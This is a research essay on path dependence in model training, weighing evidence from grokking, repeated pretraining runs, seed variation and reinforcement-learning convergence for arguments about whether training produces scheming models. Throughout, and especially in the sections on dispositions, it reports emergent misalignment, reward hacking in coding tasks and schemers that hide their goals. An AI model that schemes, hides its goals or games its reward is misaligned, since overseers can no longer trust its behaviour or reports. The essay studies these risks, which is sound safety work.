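Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already settled, and it was generally far more stable. More pretraining usually made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, but language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. In some cases, longer pretraining also made fine-tuning OLMo on school mathematics problems less stable. Kwok and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the pretraining data made the models brittle. Springer and colleagues similarly found that extra pretraining can make a model easier to damage.

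For low path dependence, the later stability matters more than the early sensitivity. If training freely explored all the good solutions, it would keep moving between valleys, and a disturbance halfway through would be as likely to change which valley the run ends in as one at the start. In these experiments, the final valley becomes harder to change as training goes on, so more training of the same kind mostly reinforces an outcome that was set early.

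### Grokking

Sometimes, though, a network does reorganise itself late in training. In grokking, it fits the training data early but does well on new examples only after much more training. Researchers first saw this in modular addition, which works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They train a small transformer on part of the table of sums and test it on the rest. It soon memorises the training sums but fails on the others. If training on the same sums continues, often for hundreds or thousands of epochs, it eventually gets nearly all the others right too.

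During the long wait before the network generalises, the loss on the training data is already close to zero, so it puts almost no pressure on the network. Something other than that loss moves the network from a memorised table to a general rule. The simplicity argument for scheming needs the same kind of late change.

Weight decay seems to drive grokking. A footnote to *How likely is deceptive alignment?* includes a report that grokking did not happen in this example without weight decay. Hubinger thought weight decay might be enforcing a preference for simplicity that the architecture already had. He also raised the possibility that, without weight decay, the gradient is too small for anything to happen during the wait before grokking.

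Dmitry Manning-Coe's talk *Same features, different encodings* supports a role for weight decay. While accuracy is stuck, the weights typically shrink exponentially with epochs. The time to grok appears to follow a power law in the strength of the decay over more than four orders of magnitude. We would expect a power law if the network groks only after its memorising weights have shrunk by a fixed factor, because that takes time proportional to 1/(λη).

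Other choices affect the delay too. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* reports that the position of the normalisation layers strongly changes how fast grokking happens. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay before generalisation by changing a network's starting weights. They trained a smaller, weaker network first, then copied its embedding (the part that turns inputs into lists of numbers) into the larger network before training that one. Because the delay depends this much on the set-up in small networks, it is hard to predict for much larger ones.

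### Does grokking show that the route doesn't matter?

Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence because the network always ends up with exactly the right algorithm, whatever it did during the long stretch of training before it generalized.

Carlsmith replies that the order of learning could matter even if every run ends at the same algorithm. Training might always reach that algorithm only because it is the easiest to build in steps. To rule this out, one would have to know which other algorithms fit the data and show that training's inductive biases favour the one it finds over the others.

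*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence on whether the path of training affects the final network. It compared networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task steadily. Both kinds learned the same features, but they could differ in how efficiently they encoded them, by up to a factor of ten according to the talk. In one task, recognising the phase of a simple model of a magnet, the networks learned to calculate the magnet's energy. So Hubinger's reading holds up for what these networks compute, but less well for how they store it. The difference in storage counts against a strict version of the simplicity argument, since some runs ended with much less compact versions of the same features.

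The strength of the preference may also matter. A memorised table needs a separate entry for every sum, while a rule that covers all of them can be far more compact, so weight decay pushes strongly towards the rule. Two goals that produce the same behaviour in training might differ much less in the weights they need, and the pressure to replace one with the other would then be weak.

By the earlier arithmetic, with the DeepSeek schedule and a weight decay of 0.1, shrinking an unsupported structure to a tenth of its size would take roughly 9 trillion tokens at the peak learning rate. In the last 5 trillion tokens of that run, when the learning rate is low, decay would shrink it by only about 12%. A reorganisation that relies on weight decay would therefore have to begin well before the end of the run. The gradients could replace a structure much faster if the replacement improved predictions.

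### Is there grokking in language-model pretraining?

Grokking as originally described requires a network to see the same examples many times. Pretraining mostly makes a single pass through the data, so a late change usually has little gap to close between loss on training text and loss on new text. Recent studies have looked for a more limited effect, a delay between when a model learns particular material and when it can apply that material in other contexts.

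Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in each layer. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense or specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss settled later. They call this delayed improvement local grokking, and found no single moment at which the whole model changed.

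The sudden rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and mainly used questions that it eventually answered consistently. Each group's accuracy therefore has to rise around that time, whatever happens inside the model. "Memorised" also has an unusual meaning here, because in a single pass through the data the loss on a text can settle before the model has seen that text.

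Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further problems with Li and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay might not come from pretraining alone. They also defined grokking from the training loss, without a separate set of unseen examples.

Muckatira and colleagues built such a set from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens of web text. Then they separated pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in that text from the rest. For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second, usually by 100 to 900 steps. Random divisions of the same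 size rarely produced delays as long. A sixth kind showed no delay.

This is a cleaner comparison, but phrases that occur in web text are probably made of more common words, which could make them easier even if the model never saw the exact phrase. The random divisions don't test for that. The five kinds of grammar also come from a collection of 67 that was filtered to remove those the model learned too early or never learned well. And the delay is short and comes at the beginning of training, while the overall loss is still falling smoothly.

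Copying is another ability that can appear abruptly. Muckatira and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that language models learn to copy text in a way that resembles grokking, as they develop induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* counts induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because they form at around the same point in training in models of many sizes and designs. The commenter adds that the timing is very sensitive to how the model represents word positions.

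In all these cases a model gains an ability, whereas Hebbar and Hubinger's low path dependence picture requires later circuits to destroy earlier ones. They wonder whether "general intelligence circuitry" might develop late in training and wipe out large numbers of older circuits because it handles more cases with fewer parameters. The closest thing in these studies is a reorganisation of OLMoE's routing. After the loss on a set of texts had settled, the model kept changing which experts handled them, and similar texts increasingly followed similar routes. Li and colleagues did not test whether this removed anything the model had learned earlier, or whether a second run would have ended with the same routes.

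## Do repeated runs end up behaving the same way?

The most direct way to test whether runs end up behaving the same way is to train a model again with a new seed and compare the two results. When researchers do this with small language models, the resulting models have nearly the same loss and similar average scores, but they answer many individual questions differently. Some also follow different rules on inputs unlike the training data. Nobody appears to have published repeated runs near frontier scale, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier models.

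### Fifty small pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run trained on the same collection of English text for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how the documents were grouped into batches.

Most runs of a given size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, whose loss spiked during training and whose final accuracy was well below the others'.

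Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, 0.5 would mean the same choice on about 62% of questions. The early peak may only reflect all the models favouring the same wrong answers at first. After step 10,000, each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers, but no closer to the other models' answers.

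The experiment also tested whether the middle of a run predicts its end. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics on the weights at each checkpoint and used them to sort the checkpoints into five states. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy declined. Even so, reliably forecasting final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

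### Closer to the data, further from each other

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used these models to track how alike the runs were throughout training. If p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to the next token s, their measure is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, with five seeds at each size. They found four phases:

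| Phase | Steps | How alike the runs are | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; every token gets a similar probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | How to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Rises slowly in larger models | Better use of context, starting around the time induction heads form |

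The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. To see how this can happen, suppose four words could come next, with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Two untrained models give each word 0.25, so their predictions are identical and both have an average loss of 1.386. After some training, one gives the words 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Both losses are now 1.219, close to the lowest possible value of 1.194, but the divergence between the models has risen from 0 to 0.102.

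Models that reach the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions, but a low loss guarantees little agreement unless it is very close to that floor. Let ε be the gap between a model's loss and the floor. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that turning one model's predictions into those of another with the same gap requires moving at most √(2ε) of its probability, on average. Under the Chinchilla formula, Llama-3-8B has a gap of about 0.205, so the limit is 64%. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the limit is about 35%. Real models probably agree much more than that, but low loss alone doesn't guarantee it. The limit also applies only to text like the training data.

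In the last phase of training, repeated runs of larger models converged faster than those of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models never really converged, and ended about as far apart as they began, when they were all guessing almost at random.

The average also hides differences between types of word. Runs ended close together on common words, function words such as "the" and "of", and very predictable tokens. They ended further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Agreement was weakest on rare words, where the models had the fewest training examples, and the runs were further apart there at the end of training than before it. Scheming concerns behaviour in situations that may be rare in training or missing from it, so average agreement could be a poor guide.

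The overall pattern, in which runs grow apart and then slowly come back together, seems more reliable than the exact phases. Repeated runs of BERT showed the same pattern, but the first three phases occurred while the learning rate was still warming up, which may have affected them. The five seeds also appear to include one of the two outlying runs with 410 million parameters, which could make the largest models look less alike than ordinary runs would be.

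### Same training score, different rules

The best-known test on unfamiliar inputs is the BERT experiment that Hubinger cited as evidence for high path dependence. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added to the model.

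On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and a typical pair of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words and ignore grammar. If a doctor visited a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

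The models varied much less on most of the other test categories, so they hadn't diverged in every respect. But the difference was more than noise in the scores. *BERTs of a feather* suggests that the loss surface has many minima that attract training equally, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) fits this explanation. In that work, the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate valleys of the loss surface.

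In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. This example is closer to the scheming case because two different rules fit the training task. The correct rule for English moves the main verb's helper, so "the dog that can swim does bark" becomes "does the dog that can swim bark?". A simpler rule moves the first helper, which gives "can the dog that swim does bark?". The question examples in the training data never distinguished the two rules, although other sentences provided indirect evidence for one or the other.

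Zhao and colleagues trained each version with 80 random seeds. When 90% of the indirect evidence favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. Even when all the indirect evidence favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one. The runs lasted 600,000 steps, so stopping too early is a less likely explanation for the split.

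This split is evidence that runs don't all end in the same model, but it is compatible with equilibrium if direct draws would give the two rules in the same proportions.

### Do dispositions vary between runs?

Grammar rules are very different from goals. Some recent experiments repeat training and measure behavior more closely related to goals, such as how readily a model cheats or causes harm.

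In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They scored each model's answers to 240 unrelated prompts for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared the scores with those of models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither. The table shows how many points lower the models trained on insecure code scored than those trained on secure code, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

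| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

All ten results in the table point in the same direction and differ in the size of the effect, so "misaligned on only one seed" makes the runs sound more different than they were. Llama's 0.99 missed the threshold for significance, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 met it. The largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, was in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models that counted as consistent.

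Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task, but the timing also varied between seeds. In Qwen3-235B's runs of about 40 steps, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 20 would probably have produced an acceptable model with the first seed and a misaligned one with the second.

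There is also some evidence for low path dependence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to push the model towards other solutions. They found no run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions might still exist, but changing the schedule was not enough to reach one.

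Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The best evidence on its timing comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). *SimHack* used reinforcement learning to train models on coding problems with a known loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited it. For each of eight training recipes, it ran a 4-billion-parameter model with ten seeds and used the median step from five runs to predict the median from the other five. The predictions were off by about 24% on average.

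Even five repeats of a run gave only a rough idea of when the same recipe would produce hacking. A run that starts hacking late might eventually catch up with one that starts early. But a developer has to stop training at some point, and the choice of seed could then decide whether the final model hacks. Reinforcement learning also adds its own instability.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that the direction of the effect was predictable but its size varied. It tested five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though part of that difference came from randomness in generating the answers.

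Those experiments all start from a single pretrained copy of each model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) also repeated pretraining in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the particular pretraining run affected which harmful requests a 1-billion-parameter model refused much more than the pretraining data or the seed of its safety training did. Repeating only the last stage of training can therefore make a disposition look more stable than it is.

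Some apparent differences between runs may come from poor tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences in gender bias between seeds, but suspected that their bias tests were unreliable. These experiments also measure visible tendencies rather than scheming. A schemer would hide its goal, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a goal might vary between runs.

### Do the differences shrink with scale?

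These results may mean that training has low path dependence for loss but high path dependence for particular behaviours. Alternatively, the differences between runs may be a weakness of small models that will shrink as models grow.

Zhao and colleagues found some support for the second reading in an experiment with Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the model further on news articles and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group hardly ever gave an answer in the right format, while the other did at least as well as guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around the level of guessing or better. The split did not show up in the training loss, whose values across seeds formed a single smooth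 peak.

Larger pretraining runs also have fairly stable average scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds was below one percentage point on all but two benchmarks, which have fewer than 200 questions each. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data in a fixed order. The different results could be due to model size, the choice of benchmarks, or other details of training.

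Similar average scores are weak evidence that runs behave the same way. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a relative of BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions with five random seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.24 percentage points, but a typical pair of models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

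Larger models don't always vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The larger model's test error had a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.80 for the smaller one. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the figures were 2.08 and 0.21. The larger model's variation seems to reflect unstable fine-tuning, so it may be better evidence about failed runs than about which of several equally good solutions a run reaches.

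The two readings are compatible if scale mainly makes runs more alike in behavior that the training data determines. Larger models more reliably learn an ability that lowers the loss, so differences in ability shrink. When two rules fit the training data about equally well, extra capacity doesn't obviously make every run learn the same one. In the experiment on forming questions, three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models could apply a rule consistently, but different runs learned different rules, so the larger models differed more sharply from each other.

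The scheming arguments depend on the assumption that schemers and non-schemers do equally well in training, so which one a run produces is more like which grammar rule a model learns than whether it gains a new ability. That favours the first reading here. The evidence is still thin, because the clearest example comes from tiny models and an artificial language. A strong enough inductive bias could also lead nearly all large runs to the same goal.

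### Why a single final run can't settle it

The ten models from Madaan and colleagues appear to be the largest published set of repeated pretraining runs. Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, was trained on about 71 times as many tokens, and frontier models are far larger. Repeats are uncommon even at 3 billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its pretraining comparisons, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and notes that other work at this scale often relies on single runs. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) ran two of its 3-billion-parameter configurations with three seeds and everything else once.

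The main obstacle to repeating training runs is cost. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models that PolyPythias extends, reports that properly training several copies of each model would have been "ruinously expensive", with 25 seeds costing about $10 million in computation. A frontier developer would have to pay for its largest training run again with every repeat.

A single training run can't show how much runs vary, however carefully developers examine the model. The checkpoints all come from the same run, and fine-tuning the model several times shows only the variation that arises in the later stages. Comparing the model with the previous one doesn't help much either, because the data, size and method have usually changed too.

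Even a few repeats could easily miss rare outcomes. If 26% of runs ended with a different kind of goal, ten runs would still all agree about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of runs differ, a developer would need about 80 runs that all agreed. The developer would also need a test that could tell the two kinds of goal apart.

### What agreement would leave open

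If a developer repeated a frontier run many times and every model behaved alike, including on unfamiliar inputs, that would answer Carlsmith's question about different random starting weights. It would not show whether building a model in steps affects where training ends, because all the runs might learn things in the same order.

Results from small models suggest this is realistic. In van der Wal and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models, the first change of state came at about step 2,000 in every run, and the last came around step 100,000, typically give or take about 1,600 steps. Many abilities also seem to appear at similar points in training across seeds and model sizes.

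Under Hubinger's high path dependence story, runs with different seeds could therefore agree perfectly, if they all took the same route to deception. Comparing the finished models by number or simplicity might then predict the wrong result, and repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to deliberately change the order in which a model learns things, for example by teaching it about its training process before or after it has learned the intended objective. Reordering the data may not be enough, since it did not change the order of the broad phases in the curriculum experiments on language models.

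## Are reinforcement-learning runs stopped before they converge?

Judging by the runs with public details, developers stop most reinforcement-learning runs before they converge, usually because more training costs too much or because a score they care about starts to fall. A few long runs have come close to a plateau in average reward. Even in those runs, the outcome may still depend on the starting model, because it largely determines which well-rewarded behaviours the run reinforces.

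### How long the runs last

One of the best-documented cases is Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After releasing it, they continued the run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1. VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as saying that the extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs and raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than five points. The developers stopped because compute was limited, and noted that performance "had not yet fully saturated".

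AIML-TUDA, a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, tried something similar with the 7-billion-parameter version. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports that 1,850 more steps on the same data raised the average instruction-following score by 6.6 points. The logic score didn't change, the mathematics score fell by 0.5 points and the open-ended chat score fell by 10.5. The model had levelled off on some tasks, but its behaviour on others was still changing a lot.

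*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model from 200 to 350 steps. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

Reinforcement learning has also used much less computation than pretraining in most published cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining computation, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that preference tuning and reinforcement learning took 96,561 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 9% of what the base model took.

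Reinforcement learning's share of training computation is growing. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning computation between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, in experiments with a tiny 20-million-parameter model, that the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But a developer who splits the budget optimally still stops reinforcement learning once more computation would help more elsewhere, which may be well before a plateau.

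The table includes a run by Khatri and colleagues, discussed below, and the second reinforcement-learning stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Steps vary in size between runs, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| Run | Steps of reinforcement learning | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 750 | Developers later resumed it |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters | 2,300 | Still improving |
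| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 1,700 | Preference rewards used only in the last 400 steps |
| Darmstadt's Olmo 3.1 Think, 7 billion parameters | 3,350 | Some scores flat, others rising or falling |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 7,400 | Close to its estimated ceiling |

Some developers describe their runs as converged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 as running "until convergence" on various benchmarks. That presumably means the scores stopped rising, which is the weakest sense of convergence.

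The final model may not be the end point of a reinforcement-learning run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train specialists in different subjects, then replaced the later mixed stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's predictions on them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also ends with distillation. It attributes essentially all its gains in this part of training to larger and more varied sets of tasks whose answers software can check. A developer whose reward curve has gone flat can therefore make it rise again by adding new tasks.

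### Why developers stop

The simplest reason to stop a run early is the compute time it takes. Olmo 3's reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and each step of a typical run took about 1,000 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model to finish generating. At that pace, a run with as many steps as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining would last about 14 years.

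Flaws in the reward are another reason. Developers often can't measure what they want directly, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when training pushes too hard against such a model. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the second score roughly followed

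d · (a − c·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and a and c are constants fitted to the experiment. The score that matters peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1), and training beyond that lowers it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect on the large model's score as stopping early.

DeepSeek took a similar precaution in 2025. It used rewards based on people's preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Much recent training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These rewards are harder to exploit, but the coding loopholes in *SimHack* show that they can have flaws too.

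Longer training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models solved a problem in one attempt and how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the first rate and lowered the second. But on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

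Finally, developers choose models by their evaluation scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Olmo 3's developers used benchmarks and informal test questions to pick candidates from supervised fine-tuning, then averaged the weights of two models trained at different learning rates. In the next stage, which trained on pairs of better and worse answers, they found that early stopping was important for good performance. A model chosen because it scored best among the available checkpoints could still change with further training.

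### Reward curves with a ceiling

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can reach a plateau comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that were correct on 1,000 problems they had held out. After the first thousand or so steps, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

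R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the share of correct attempts after C GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the share at the start of the curve.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain.
- B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For their largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues estimated A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909 from the first half of training. The second half closely followed the prediction. Putting these values into the formula gives the share of the possible gain at different points:

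| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 66% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 (end of the run) | 98% |
| 200,000 (hypothetical) | 99% |

By this measure, the run had almost reached its performance ceiling. But even at that ceiling, more than a third of attempts on the held-out problems would fail. The ceiling also depended on the recipe. In smaller tests, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, larger batches raised it to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.71. A plateau under one recipe is therefore weak evidence that training can't produce better behaviour.

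The estimated ceiling also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A power law fitted to the same run put the ceiling at 1.0, while the actual results were levelling off near 0.65. Less stable recipes never reached a plateau, because their performance began to break down after a few thousand GPU-hours.

Three repeats of a smaller run had estimated ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so average reward seems fairly repeatable, as average scores are across repeated pretraining runs.

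A run can reach this kind of plateau while barely erasing its starting weights. Khatri and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by about 0.004% over 7,400 steps.

### When a flat curve means that exploration has stopped

A flat reward curve can mean that the model has found the best behaviour available to it or that it no longer explores other behaviours. The training method makes these cases hard to tell apart.

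Most of the runs above use versions of GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Updates make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, because they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds either 1% or 99% of the time gets no signal from about 85% of its groups.

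Researchers track exploration with entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. In entropy collapse, entropy falls sharply early in training, and the model then keeps giving nearly the same answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that added a reward for higher entropy. The setting that better prevented collapse also gave better test results, so at least part of the earlier plateau came from lost exploration.

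Low entropy isn't enough to identify the cause, though. A model that has found the single best answer to a question should also have low entropy on it. Two runs by Khatri and colleagues with different batch sizes lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, but the one with larger batches performed much better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the link between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task, and that performance could keep improving without any loss of entropy.

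A better test is to restore exploration and see whether the reward rises again. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this in a long NVIDIA run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers sampled answers with extra randomness, changed the update rule to favour unlikely tokens and used a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. Near the end of the first stage, performance on validation problems became unstable and fell. They then replaced the reference model with the current model, cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients and resumed with the same settings, and validation scores began to improve again.

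So the first stage had not reached the best reward available to this model. The test doesn't prove that lost exploration was the cause, because changing the reference also removed the penalty the model had built up by moving away from the old one. The researchers report that this penalty can come to dominate the loss and make updates smaller. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards and the number of attempts, so their gains are harder to interpret.

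Developers also save computation by dropping problems that the model already usually solves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the performance ceiling. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers removed problems that the starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. These methods mostly stop training on a task before performance on it peaks, which leaves little room for the later changes that the simplicity argument depends on. Updates from other tasks can still change how the model handles that task.

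### What full convergence would keep from the starting model

Suppose a run with a KL penalty did converge completely. We can work out exactly where it would end if the model could represent any set of probabilities. Take a single prompt and write:

- y for a complete output, including any reasoning before the answer;
- π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives that output;
- π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it (the reference is usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began);
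- r(y) for the reward the output gets;
- β for the strength of the penalty, which is greater than zero.

Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums run over all possible outputs. The second one is the KL divergence from the reference model. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

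β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the best possible model is exactly π*. In short form,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This looks like the equilibrium formula for training from random weights, with the reference model in place of the fixed distribution over weights. For any two outputs y₁ and y₂, it gives

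π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model was 500 times as likely to produce the first output as the second, the fully converged model is too. More training can't change that, because the objective is already at its maximum.

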